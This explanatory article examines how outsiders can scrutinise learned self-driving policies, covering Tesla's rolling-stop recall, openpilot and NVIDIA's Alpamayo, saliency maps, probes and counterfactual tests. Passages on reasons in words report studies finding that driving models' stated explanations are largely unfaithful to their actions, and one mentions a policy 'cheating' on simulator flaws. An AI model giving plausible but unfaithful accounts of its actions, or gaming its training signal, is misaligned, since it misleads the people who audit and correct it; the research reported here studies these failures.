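# Public scrutiny of self-driving cars whose driving is learned rather than programmed

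## How published driving rules became a public demand, and what learned driving changed

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes using data from cameras and other sensors. The part of the system that determines how the car moves, based on that data, is called the driving policy. For many years engineers wrote much of that policy by hand, as explicit conditions and thresholds in code for when to stop, when to yield and how much room to leave a cyclist. The governments that first asked how such cars would behave, in 2016 and 2017, mostly had this kind of software in mind, and they wanted openness about its rules.

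Since then, several developers have replaced much of the handwritten code with a neural network that learns to drive from recorded driving. Even if a company published all the code that runs such a network in the car, a reader could not tell from it whether the car stops at a red light. Regulators, city officials, journalists and researchers outside the company need other evidence to judge how the car drives.

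### A red light in a modular system

In a modular self-driving system, separately built parts each do one job and pass their results to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, often with radar and laser sensors, collect raw data. Localization software compares the data with a stored map to work out where the car is. Perception software finds and classifies what is around the car, such as a red traffic light. Prediction software forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and control software turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

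The decision to stop is made in the planning step. An engineer might have hand-coded a rule that, much simplified, sets the car's speed at the line to zero if the signal for its lane is red and the car can still stop before the line. Someone with access to the code could find that rule, look up the threshold behind "can still stop", and ask who chose that number and why.

Even when driving rules were programmed, reading them had limits. Perception often relied on machine learning, so a reader could learn from the planning code what the car would do once it recognized a red light, but not how often it would miss one.

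### What governments asked for

In September 2016 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set out its expectations in the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. The policy was voluntary guidance for developers and included a 15-point safety assessment. Two of the points concern driving rules.

NHTSA wanted developers to have documented plans for complying with traffic law, and wanted cars to obey it throughout their operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. The agency's list of example abilities includes responding to traffic signals and stop signs. But the agency accepted that a safe driver sometimes breaks a rule, for instance by crossing a double line to get past a broken-down vehicle. It suggested that developers might record data to prove that such a maneuver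 promoted safety.

The other was ethics. NHTSA named three aims of most drivers, safety, mobility and legality, and pointed out that they can conflict. If a double-parked car blocks the lane, the car behind can stay legal by waiting, or keep moving by crossing the yellow line, which is illegal and perhaps dangerous. The agency wrote that "algorithms for resolving these conflict situations should be developed transparently", with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

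NHTSA was asking how developers make the choice. It did not ask them to publish source code, though "publish the algorithm" is an easy shorthand for the demand. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Fact Sheet* on the policy shows the assumption about software most plainly. It rewords the ethics item as how vehicles "are programmed to address conflict dilemmas" and the legal item as how they "are programmed to comply with all applicable traffic laws".

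NHTSA did consider machine learning. Its full policy attributes a car's choices to "programmed decision rules or machine learning procedures" and warns that software can embody an ethical rule nobody intended. The warning still holds, but the proposed remedy suits learned driving less well. NHTSA wanted developers to make such judgments "consciously and intentionally", which is easiest when the software has an identifiable place where somebody settles the conflict.

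Germany followed in June 2017. An ethics commission of lawyers, engineers, philosophers, industry executives and a bishop, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, drew up twenty rules, which appear in the federal transport ministry (BMVI) report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). In Rule 12 the commission held that the public is entitled to information about new technologies and their use. It wanted guidance for deploying and programming automated vehicles to be "as transparent as possible", communicated in public, and open to review by a competent independent body. This transparency applied to the guidance that programmers would follow and, again, not to the code. The commission assumed that programmers would put what the guidance required into the car. Rule 7, for example, requires that systems "be programmed to accept damage to animals or property"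 where this prevents injury to people. In August the federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

The BMVI commission did think about learning software, and it drew a line that now looks slightly misplaced. It separated systems that engineers train during development from "self-learning" systems that go on changing in use, and it wanted the self-learning kind kept away from safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty that they could meet the safety requirements. But developers of today's learned driving policies generally train the network themselves and then send a finished version to the cars. That puts the policy on the side of the line that worried the commission less, and its behavior is still not something anyone can read. (Cars do adapt a little in use.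 According to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, a Tesla that slows for a speed camera will stop doing so there once its driver has overridden it twice.)

### The same red light in an end-to-end system

In an end-to-end system, a network trained as a whole turns sensor data into a planned path or into control commands, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. Its inputs are camera images, the car's own motion and the route. The computer multiplies and adds these inputs through many layers, using numbers called weights that were set in training, and repeats the calculation many times a second. If training went well, the path ends at the stop line when the light ahead is red.

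A learned driving system still has a program that loads the weights, feeds in the images and does the arithmetic. Its code would be the same if the network ran every red light. Whatever makes the car stop is spread across a great many weights. Nebot and Berrio Perez put NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo at around 10 billion parameters.

Many current end-to-end systems keep intermediate results that a person can inspect, such as detected objects or a map of occupied space. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, calls the term "end-to-end" "increasingly overloaded". In its narrow sense it means going straight from camera to steering, but these systems also count because developers train their parts together for the sake of the final plan. Such a system may therefore produce a readable result like "signal: red". But the planning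 part is learned too, and nothing guarantees that it treats that result as a condition for stopping, as the hand-coded rule did.

### How a network learns to stop

Training usually begins with imitation, using recordings of people driving. For each recorded moment, the network uses its weights to compute an action from the sensor data. In the simplest version, the training program measures the gap between that action and the human driver's, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over an enormous number of moments. People in the recordings brake at red lights, so weights that produce braking at red lights shrink the gap.

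Nothing in the training specifies that the red light is the reason to stop. Red lights tend to coincide with brake lights on the car in front and cross traffic starting to move. A network that relied partly on those cues could score well on most recordings but misjudge an empty intersection at night. Testing is needed to find out whether a particular network does this.

Cars that learn by imitating people can also copy their illegal driving. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) on a live stream in August 2023 and said it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes the car slowing at one stop sign without halting and rolling over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5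 percent of people fully stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. The public rule thus reached the car through training, whereas the rolling stops behind Tesla's 2022 recall had been an explicit feature. Later in the drive, the car nearly ran a red light and Musk had to intervene.

Errors also compound when a car learns by imitation, a weakness that Guan and colleagues trace through the research. Once the car strays from what a competent driver would have done, it faces a situation that the recordings rarely contain, so its next action is likely to be worse.

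Developers therefore add a second stage. In reinforcement learning, the network drives, often in simulation, and a scoring formula rewards some outcomes and penalizes others. Nebot and Berrio Perez list wider safety margins, smoothness, legality and fewer human interventions among what the formula can reward. Developers can also collect preference data by having people rate possible maneuvers, then train the network to favor the ones rated higher.

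Something like a written rule returns at this stage. A penalty for entering an intersection on red could well be one explicit line in the training program. But that line stays with the developer, and it competes with the other terms in the score. Its effect on the car is a tendency, perhaps a very strong one, that nobody can confirm by reading the line. Outsiders could still learn a good deal about what a company wanted its network to do from the scoring formula and the instructions to raters. Release notes do not supply that information. Tesla wrote in its April 2026 notes for FSD v14.3, reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), that it had upgraded the reinforcement learning stage, "resulting in improvements in a wide variety of driving scenarios". The August notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026) repeat the same sentence, which does not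 indicate what the score rewards.

### When the industry shifted

The idea of learned driving is older than the public demand for published driving rules. A research system called ALVINN mapped road images to steering commands before modern deep learning. In 2016, the year of the US policy, NVIDIA showed that a network could learn to steer from camera images alone, though only in fairly simple highway driving.

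The commercial shift to learned driving is usually dated to Tesla's FSD version 12, which reached customers in 2024. In release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, Tesla said that a single network replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" for driving on city streets. Tesla kept hand-coded commands for highways until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025), so accounts in which version 12 replaced the whole system at once date the full change some months too early. Version 13 followed that November, and version 15 began reaching customers on November 21, 2026.

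Elluswamy gave a reason for the change in a talk reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The older modular approach was "so much easier to debug", he said, but "codifying human values was really difficult". Codified values were more or less what the two governments had hoped to see in 2016 and 2017.

Tesla is one of several companies developing learned driving. The British developer Wayve trains one large model for the entire driving task. Rivian trains a model that goes from raw sensor data to the vehicle's path, and Mercedes-Benz has been working with NVIDIA on a system for its CLA car. Nebot and Berrio Perez expected both carmakers to bring supervised end-to-end driving to customers during 2026.

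### Hybrids, and who applies the label

Many of these systems combine learned and rule-based driving. NVIDIA's design with Mercedes runs a learned policy beside a rule-based one, and an evaluator switches to the rule-based one when confidence in the learned policy drops. The evaluator is a runtime guard, a separate check in the car that can block or change what the learned policy proposes.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains its model end to end but keeps explicit representations of objects and road layout inside it, as it explained in its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It also has a separate safety check on what the learned driver proposes. Gravell's personal write-up of that post, *Waymo AI*, describes the check as "presumably not learned", which suggests that even an attentive outsider could not be sure from the company's account.

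Waymo (2026) has since argued that purely end-to-end networks risk "black box failures". Its vice president for onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, made a similar case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), noting that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. The worry is reasonable, but Waymo also has a commercial interest in raising it because its rivals advertise a more purely end-to-end approach.

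The label "end-to-end" deserves similar caution, because outsiders usually get it from the developer. Tesla's notes for version 13, which Teslarati reproduced, announced upgrades to "every part of the end-to-end driving network", and Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, quotes the same phrase from the notes for version 15. Readers can't tell from this phrase whether any hand-coded check remains. Guan and colleagues excluded proprietary systems from their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them. A more useful question than whether a system is end-to-end is whether anything else in the car can stop it if the network proposes a path through a red light.

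### Who is supposed to be watching

How a company builds its driving software does not determine who must supervise it. With driver assistance, a human driver must supervise at all times. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task without supervision, within stated limits. Engineers use the finer scale of SAE levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a person could drive). NHTSA's main distinction was between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over monitoring the road from the human. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over driving when the system signals.

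How much of the driving a car does is a poor guide to its category. FSD (Supervised), the version Tesla sells to car owners, can steer, brake, change lanes and handle intersections for an entire trip, but it is still driver assistance. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, with an ADS. Tesla also has a vehicle in the ADS category. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin in September 2026, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese-language history of the program. Tesla's driver assistance and robotaxis share technology, and its 2025 robotaxi trials used version 13 of FSD.

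A supervised car's safety record can reflect its driver's interventions as well as the car's own driving. If the car heads into a red light and the driver brakes, the trip ends without a crash because of the driver. Tesla claims that version 15 improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea points out that the company has not disclosed the starting figure.

### What people want from "the algorithm"

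People who ask to see a car's algorithm tend to conflate three goals. The first is to predict what the car will do. A pedestrian about to step off the curb wants to know that it will stop, but doesn't much care why. The second is to judge the car's priorities, such as whether it will cross a yellow line to save its passenger a minute, or how much it will delay the trip to give a cyclist more room. The third is to hold someone responsible when the car makes a mistake.

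A hand-coded rule partly met all of these wishes at once. An engineer could read the condition to learn when the car should stop and the threshold to see a trade-off, and the company's records could show who had approved the rule. With a learned policy, each wish has to be met separately. Predicting what the car will do requires evidence of how it behaves at many red lights, including in rain, in low sun and with a truck blocking half the view. The developer's priorities are partly visible in its choice of recordings, its scoring formula and its instructions to raters, so human decisions can still be examined, but in the training process rather than in the car's code.

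Assigning responsibility depends least on reading the software. In Rule 10, the BMVI commission recognized that accountability was moving from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that make policy and legal decisions. In Rule 16, it wanted cars to record who was responsible for control and when control changed hands. If a car runs a red light, an investigator can use that record to tell whether a person or the system was driving, without understanding the system's weights.

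## What the code, the weights and the car's own explanations reveal

Tesla's recall of a feature called "rolling stop" is a good example of what outsiders can do with a written driving rule, and of what they still cannot see. Tesla sent the feature to early testers of its Full Self-Driving software in October 2020. It let a car pass through an all-way stop, an intersection with a stop sign on every approach, without halting. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to disable it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form on which a manufacturer describes a defect to the regulator, Tesla listed seven conditions that all had to hold before a car would roll:

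- The driver had turned the feature on in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was traveling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- No road into the intersection had a speed limit above 30 mph.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

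Someone living near an intersection could use that list to predict what a Tesla with the feature on would do there. If the streets had 25 mph limits and nobody was around, the car would roll through at up to 5.6 mph. If one of the cross streets had a 35 mph limit, it would stop. The resident could also object to something specific, for instance that the law requires a full stop even when nobody is around. Tesla disabled the feature in a software update planned for early February 2022, and engineers didn't have to design a new behavior because the car already made a full stop whenever a condition wasn't met.

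The public got the list of conditions late, though. The feature had been on the road for almost fifteen months when Tesla met NHTSA to discuss it on January 10 and 19. Tesla decided on the recall the next day and filed the conditions a week later. It repeated them for owners on its website, in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*. The meetings with the regulator probably got the feature removed, and publishing the conditions let everyone else see what the dispute was about.

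Even then, part of the rule stayed hidden, because Tesla did not define a "relevant" pedestrian, "near", or "sufficient" visibility. The conditions about cars and people also depended on what the software detected, which may differ from what was there. If the cameras missed a child behind a parked van, the condition was still met and the car rolled. Finding out how often that could happen, at dusk or in rain, required testing, even though the rule was written in plain English.

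A learned policy can produce a rolling stop even though no one wrote a list of conditions allowing it. When the car in Elon Musk's 2023 demonstration rolled over the line at a stop sign, there was no speed threshold for critics to dispute or setting for Tesla to turn off.

### Two driving models that anyone can download

Two current releases give a fair idea of what an outsider would get if the developer of a learned system published its files.

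The first is openpilot, software from comma.ai, which sells a small camera device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. Version 0.11 came out on March 17, 2026, according to *comma.ai openpilot*, a personal research page by kvynlim. In its release post, *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai describes two networks. One processes the camera images, and the other, much smaller, takes in two seconds of context at five frames a second and chooses the steering and speed. comma.ai trained the smaller network inside a "world model", a neural network that serves as a driving simulator. Given recent video and a steering or pedal command, the world model generates the frames that would follow. It also predicts what a driver would do next, and the smaller network learns to match those predictions. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

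The second release is NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce text and a driving path. The largest, described in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), has 34 billion parameters, and its weights went online on August 4, 2026. One part of the model, with 32 billion parameters, handles images and language. Another, with 2.3 billion, generates the path as 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds.

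| Material | openpilot 0.11 | Alpamayo 2 Super | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that runs the network | Public | Public | Check which outputs can affect the car |
| Weights | Public | Public, commercial use allowed | Run the network on chosen scenes, or modify it |
| Training method | Paper and release posts | Scripts for further training; an open simulator and training framework | Look for what the method rewards; train variants |
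| Training data | Described by size and source | Described by size and source; a separate, smaller dataset is available on conditions | Form a rough idea of what the network has seen |

Anyone can download the openpilot network that drives customers' cars, but NVIDIA intends Alpamayo to run in data centers as a "teacher." A carmaker trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the teacher's outputs, compresses it, and installs it in the car. NVIDIA's fact sheet *LLM Info* (2026) gives around the end of 2026 or early 2027 as the expected date for the first production vehicles with such students. The student has its own weights, which the carmaker may keep to itself, and even if the teacher reliably stops at red lights, that is only weak evidence that the student does.

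NVIDIA is fairly frank about the limits of its openness. The same fact sheet lists "Alpamayo is open source" as a common error, because the training data is private and the datasets NVIDIA offers come with a revocable license. The main public dataset holds 1,700 hours of driving from 25 countries, while Alpamayo 2 Super was trained on roughly 115,000 hours. The dataset's license covers internal development of automated vehicles with NVIDIA technology, forbids redistribution, and expires twelve months after download. It is not clear that the license would allow a journalist to audit the data and publish examples.

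### What the code still settles

Published code can settle whether a given part of a learned system can affect the car at all. openpilot can display lane lines and road edges, but it does not steer by them, though a person watching the screen would naturally assume it does. comma.ai states that these outputs are for display only, except that information about the car ahead feeds a fallback. A reader can check that in the code because it depends on how the parts connect, not on what the weights do.

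Some readable limits remain. comma.ai's *Limitations*, in the openpilot documentation, explains that the system may steer, accelerate and brake only up to a certain force. In *openpilot 0.11*, the company describes its safety checks as threshold comparisons, simple enough that engineers need only test values close to each boundary. These thresholds are as easy to read as Tesla's 5.6 mph figure, but a cap on braking force doesn't show whether the network will brake for a red light.

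Open code also lets outsiders put a rule back. FrogPilot (2024), an independently modified version of openpilot, gained an option that makes the car stop completely when it detects a stop sign at low speed. The developer added it to prevent "California Stops", a nickname for rolling stops.

Documentation is a less reliable guide than code. The cruise control part of the *Limitations* page says that openpilot does not detect traffic signs or stop lights, but in 2022 comma.ai announced, in *openpilot 0.9.0*, an experimental mode in which the car stops for both. Both statements can be true. The company wrote that the models "are never explicitly told about traffic-lights or stop signs" and had learned to obey them anyway, so the car can brake for a light that no part of the software reports detecting. An official who read only the documentation could still misunderstand how the car behaves in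 that mode.

### Running the weights

Nobody can tell how a network handles red lights by reading its weights, but anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run it. A researcher can feed in a recording of a car approaching a red light and check whether the planned path ends before the line. The researcher can then change the light to green and run the network again, then restore the red and erase the car braking in front. If the path stops short of the line only when the other car is there, the network has learned to follow brake lights. This test is easy to repeat on recordings from a thousand intersections.

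Developers learn about their own networks in the same way. Engineers at comma.ai could not tell from the code whether their new model would settle at a sensible highway speed, so they tested it on an empty simulated highway at several starting speeds. The company admits that its earlier models "did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway".

A university laboratory could obtain the equipment, though most city governments could not. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super on a single data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and measured peak use of about 70 gigabytes. The two earlier Alpamayo models need 24 gigabytes. Choosing scenes is harder, because a network that passes on every clip in a collection may fail on one that the collector never thought of. Testers also need a simulator to see how one small error leads to the next, which recorded clips cannot show.

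### What data and rewards disclose about intent

Weights show what a network does on a given scene. The training material gives some indication of what the developer wanted, and sometimes of where the network is likely to be weak.

comma.ai's aim is to have the car drive like the people in its recordings. In *openpilot 0.9.0* the company wrote that in experimental mode the car goes at the speed "the model thinks a human would drive". For version 0.11 it trained the world model on 2.5 million minutes of video, about 42,000 hours, which it collected from its users' cars and did not label. From that description alone, a reader could guess that the policy might pick up rolling stops, since most drivers make them. FrogPilot's option suggests that the guess was right, although a developer's remark about "California Stops" is hardly a measurement.

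A filter on the training data would be more informative. According to Musk, Tesla deliberately trained its system to obey stop signs, so somebody must have decided which examples to add, drop or weight more heavily. If Tesla had published a filter that discarded every approach to a stop sign in which the driver never fully stopped, it would have shown the company's intent nearly as clearly as the recall conditions did, though it would not guarantee that the car stops.

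Notes on the training process can also explain particular weaknesses. The trouble with highway speeds arose because openpilot's older simulator, which warped recorded video to fake a change in the car's position, could simulate only small departures from the recorded speed. The network was therefore rarely trained to slow down or speed up to a suitable speed. Simulated images also contain flaws, and a policy can learn to steer by them instead of by the road, which comma.ai calls cheating. One countermeasure, in version 0.9.0, was to limit the information passing from the images to the driving outputs to about 700 bits per frame. An inspector who knows this will want to see the policy tested on real video as well as in the simulator that trained it.

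The size of a training dataset, by contrast, reveals little about what it covers. NVIDIA's 115,000 hours could include many red lights at night or hardly any, and a regulator would learn more from a count of approaches to traffic lights, broken down by lighting, weather and country. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental think tank with 69 member countries, recommends encouraging developers to keep this kind of record of their training data, partly because a system trained in dry weather on simple roads may perform badly in other conditions.

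Reward terms, the parts of the scoring formula used in reinforcement learning, are the closest thing to a written statement of priorities. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces default reward functions for AlpaGym, an open framework for this kind of training. Anyone can read these defaults, but users can replace them, so a carmaker's own formula could be different. Missing terms matter too, because a car that runs a red light without hitting anything loses points only if the formula has a term for it. In the same announcement, NVIDIA describes a public driving challenge that measures how long a model drives without an at-fault incident, and gives collisions and leaving the road as examples.

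Some evidence suggests that the choice of rewards changes more than driving style. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked driving models questions about cause and effect in traffic and compared each with the general-purpose model it was built on. Training for driving had lowered accuracy by between 2 and 34 percentage points. The researchers attribute the variation to the makeup of the rewards rather than to model size or architecture.

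### Maps of what the network looked at

Files and training records don't explain why a car acted as it did on a particular occasion. Researchers have several methods for explaining a single action, and all of them need to be checked by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the action changes too. An explanation is called faithful if it passes this check and plausible if it sounds right to a person. Plausible explanations are much easier to produce than faithful ones.

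The oldest methods mark the regions of a camera image that mattered most. A saliency map is usually calculated afterwards, for instance by measuring how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Attention weights are multipliers that the network itself computes to set how strongly each part of the image counts, though later layers may still discard most of what passes through.

In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) tried to make such maps clearer by changing the training. Their network turns images from one front camera into steering, throttle and brake commands. It contains many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever the network has found a certain pattern. Without the change in training, many of these grids respond to the same spots. The researchers rescaled each grid so that its values add up to one and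 gave more weight to the more active grids. They then took the highest value across the grids at each location and added those values together. The total is higher when the grids peak in different places, and training rewarded a high total alongside good driving.

The researchers trained the network on 420,000 frames from eight towns in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. To compare versions, they used 185,000 frames from four towns and tested on routes that included two new towns. The maps became more localized, and the car broke fewer traffic rules and had a higher route completion rate than the leading systems on CARLA's public leaderboard. This counts against the common assumption that developers must give up performance to make a network more interpretable, although one simulated car with one camera is limited evidence.

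Mirzaie and Rosenhahn judged the maps by how much the highlighted regions overlapped with reference objects and how closely the amount of highlighting tracked the control commands. Overlap tests only whether a map is plausible, since a map could cover the traffic light perfectly even if the car braked for the line of cars beside it. Correlation with the commands comes closer to testing whether the map is faithful to what caused the braking, but red lights and braking occur together anyway. A faithfulness test would paint out the light, see whether the braking disappears, and then paint out an equally large patch of sky for comparison. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) covers some saliency methods that take a similar approach, altering parts of the image and recording the effect on the output.

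Even a faithful map shows only which part of a picture mattered to a decision, not why it mattered. The International Transport Forum makes this point and reproduces an example in which almost the same part of a picture lights up for two entirely different conclusions. A map highlighting a red light would look the same whether the network took the light as a reason to stop or a reason to go.

### What the network can report about the light

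Some systems produce readable intermediate results along with the path. Alpamayo 2 Super produces "meta-actions", short labels such as yield, stop or change lanes. On its internal test sets, NVIDIA reports overlap scores of 74.59 out of 100 for the part of the label about sideways movement and 61.91 for the part about speed, which includes stopping for a light. These scores measure how accurate the labels are, not whether the path depends on them. Openpilot's code shows that the car would steer the same way without the system's lane lines, however accurate they are.

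When a network gives no readable result, researchers can train a probe, a small extra network meant to read some property, such as the color of a traffic light, from the numbers inside the large one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time End-to-End Stop Sign and Traffic Light Detection ...*, used a very similar method on openpilot. They attached two small branches to the features that the driving outputs already use. One branch finds and classifies traffic lights, and the other detects stop signs and gives a confidence score. They trained the branches on varied scenes and lighting, ran the system on comma.ai's hardware in a 2025 Nissan Leaf, and reported high accuracy and stable behavior on the road.

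Because openpilot's files are open, outsiders could give the car a "signal: red" display that its maker had not built. Wang and colleagues added the new outputs alongside the old ones so that the driving would stay the same, which means the display does not prove that the car will act on the light. The branches that produce the new outputs also have their own layers, which may do part of the recognizing. A correct reading therefore shows at most that information about the light is present in the network. To find out whether the driving policy uses that information, a researcher would have to alter the network's internal numbers until the display reads green, leave the image unchanged, and see whether the planned path now crosses the stop line.

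### Reasons in words

Vision-language-action models produce sentences that look like the most natural explanation of their driving. NVIDIA's Alpamayo generates a "chain of causation", for example that it will slow because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, and then produces a path. When NVIDIA announced the 2026 release, it wrote that developers can "tie what the model observed to the action it selected". The company also says that it uses the sentences in its safety-validation process, so they may well be presented to regulators as evidence.

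Whether a car's explanation can influence its path depends first on the design. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model ...* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that produces the reason after the decision. The network takes a dashboard image, scores four actions (go forward, stop, turn left, turn right), and passes those scores to a second part that picks from 21 possible reasons, such as "traffic light" or "obstacle: car". The researchers count 33 sensible pairs of action and reason, and their main score gives credit only when both match the human labels, so a high score means that the network names the reason a person would name. Because the second part receives the decision and sends nothing back, changing the reason could not alter the decision.

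*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns of the same danger in systems that derive text and path from shared visual features, where the text can be a rationalization after the fact. It calls for tests that alter the text. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran such tests on two earlier versions of Alpamayo and two other models, AutoVLA and ORION.

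In their first test, they left the camera images alone and changed the model's sentence before the model produced the path. They deleted the sentence, replaced it with meaningless filler, rewrote the decision, negated it, or swapped in a decision from another scene. For example, "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" became a statement that the way was clear and the car should keep its speed. If the sentence determines the path, the car should then plan to drive on.

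However, a model might react to any change of wording, so the researchers also measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it. If D is the distance between two planned paths, the effect of an edit is D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original). For example, if a negation shifts the path by 50 centimeters and a paraphrase shifts it by 40, only 10 centimeters count as a response to the meaning. For scale, the researchers compared these effects with the effect of blanking the cameras.

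Changing the meaning of the car's stated reason moved its path only a little compared with blanking the cameras, and the pattern held across models and benchmarks. Blanking the cameras is a drastic intervention, so an effect that is small by comparison is not necessarily zero. The result is rather reassuring for safety, since a car that drove into a crosswalk because of a false sentence would be worse than one that trusts its cameras. But it also means that the sentence fails as an explanation, because it supposedly gives the reason for the maneuver yet has little to do with producing it.

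In the second test, Manalu and colleagues changed the camera images instead of the words. They took the object that the model had named as its reason, erased it from every frame, and had the model write a new sentence and plan a new path. They did this for 425 cases across the two Alpamayo versions and AutoVLA. A leftover shadow or the glow of an erased car's taillights would give the object away, so the researchers threw out cases with visible traces. They also had five people rate three editing programs for realism, and the best scored 4.61 out of 5.

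If the sentence changes but the path does not, the named object was probably not the reason for the path. The sentence has missed a cause if it stays the same while the path changes. A single case can mislead, because a car facing both a pedestrian and a red light should stop even after the pedestrian is removed. From both tests, the researchers concluded that stated reasons and driving are only weakly coupled in these models. This criticism of Alpamayo's explanations was possible because NVIDIA had published the model's weights, which the researchers needed to insert their own sentences, and the dataset whose clips they edited. The newer Alpamayo 2 Super was not among the four models.

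In NVIDIA's technical report on its first Alpamayo model, reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37 percent. That seems to point the other way, but consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness. Text and path can agree because both follow from the same features, even if the text doesn't influence the path. Manalu and colleagues tested one Alpamayo version that had gone through reinforcement learning and one that they describe as trained without it, and found weak coupling in both.

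Chembu and colleagues instead tested whether models understand cause and effect in a street scene. They sorted what a camera sees into three groups. A green light is active because it is the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting at the curb is dormant because stepping into the road would affect what the car should do. A parked car on the shoulder is a distractor. They built 7,285 questions, most of them yes-or-no, from 850 recorded scenes and gave them to ten driving models and three general ones. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing.

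They also described a change to the scene, such as the light having been red, and compared the models' new paths with 1,000 reference paths. Most models either overreacted or kept the path they had planned for the original scene. Across models, how well a model answered the questions had no statistical relation to how accurate its paths were. A model might correctly answer that a red light would have stopped it and still plan to drive through. The reference paths came from software, not recorded driving. The models were also told about the change only in words, while the images still showed the original scene, so some that kept their original path may have been relying on the images. The result is still discouraging for using a model's answers as a guide to its driving.

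### Whether to require explanations

The International Transport Forum recommends designing AI systems in a way that "explains how specific decisions are made based on specific inputs". Its main reason is that after something goes wrong, investigators need to find the cause, courts need to assign liability, and the developer needs to prevent the same fault from recurring. Experts at the meeting behind the report wanted the industry to build models that are explainable from the start, instead of adding explanations to black boxes later. They also denied that explainable models must be less accurate.

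Atakishiyev and colleagues agree that explanations are useful for more than winning the public's trust. In one case they show, Tesla's Autopilot misidentified the edge marking of an exit lane as part of its own lane and steered off the road. An explanation that showed which marking the car had followed would direct engineers to the lane detection rather than the steering.

In *Glass-Box Automated Driving* (2025), Bellone, Sell and Soe argue that a language model's explanations describe the scene without helping anyone debug the system, and can be "terribly misleading". They consider a fully transparent driving system impractical, but propose readable rules for high-level decisions, such as when to change lanes, and learned networks for perception. For a red light, that would mean going back to something like the hand-coded condition. The proposal is coherent, but it would require developers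 to give up the learned planning that many of them have just adopted.

Another approach is to test how the car drives instead of asking it for reasons. Much of the argument for this comes from the Forum's own report, which compares approving an automated car to issuing a driving license. The candidate passes an eyesight check, a written test and a road test, and nobody inspects their brain. The report also argues that authorities cannot certify such a car by testing each component and adding up the results. It recommends varied, randomly chosen scenarios so that manufacturers cannot prepare for a fixed list. Behavioral tests work on both hand-coded and learned software, and a car cannot pass them by giving a convincing explanation.

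On the evidence so far, behavior is the better place to start. The Forum's experts met in January 2023, before learned driving reached customers on a large scale and well before the 2026 tests of models that explain themselves. Regulators have still not settled the question. In April 2026, a United Nations working group on vehicle rules produced a draft, UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that covers end-to-end systems and sets out initial approaches to managing their risks. The draft also notes that current rules may need review.

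But behavioral evidence is limited when a failure is rare. If a car runs one red light in 50,000, the rate alone does not show what was unusual about that intersection, and the developer cannot tell whether a repair will work at the next one like it. An explanation would help, provided it is faithful. A developer could easily meet a bare duty to explain by using a text generator that names the red light every time the car stops. It would be more useful to require the developer to show, on a sample of decisions chosen by the regulator, that removing the stated cause changes the maneuver. Tesla's seven conditions would have passed this test, because raising the speed limit on one approach to 35 mph would have made the car stop.

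## Writing down how the car must behave

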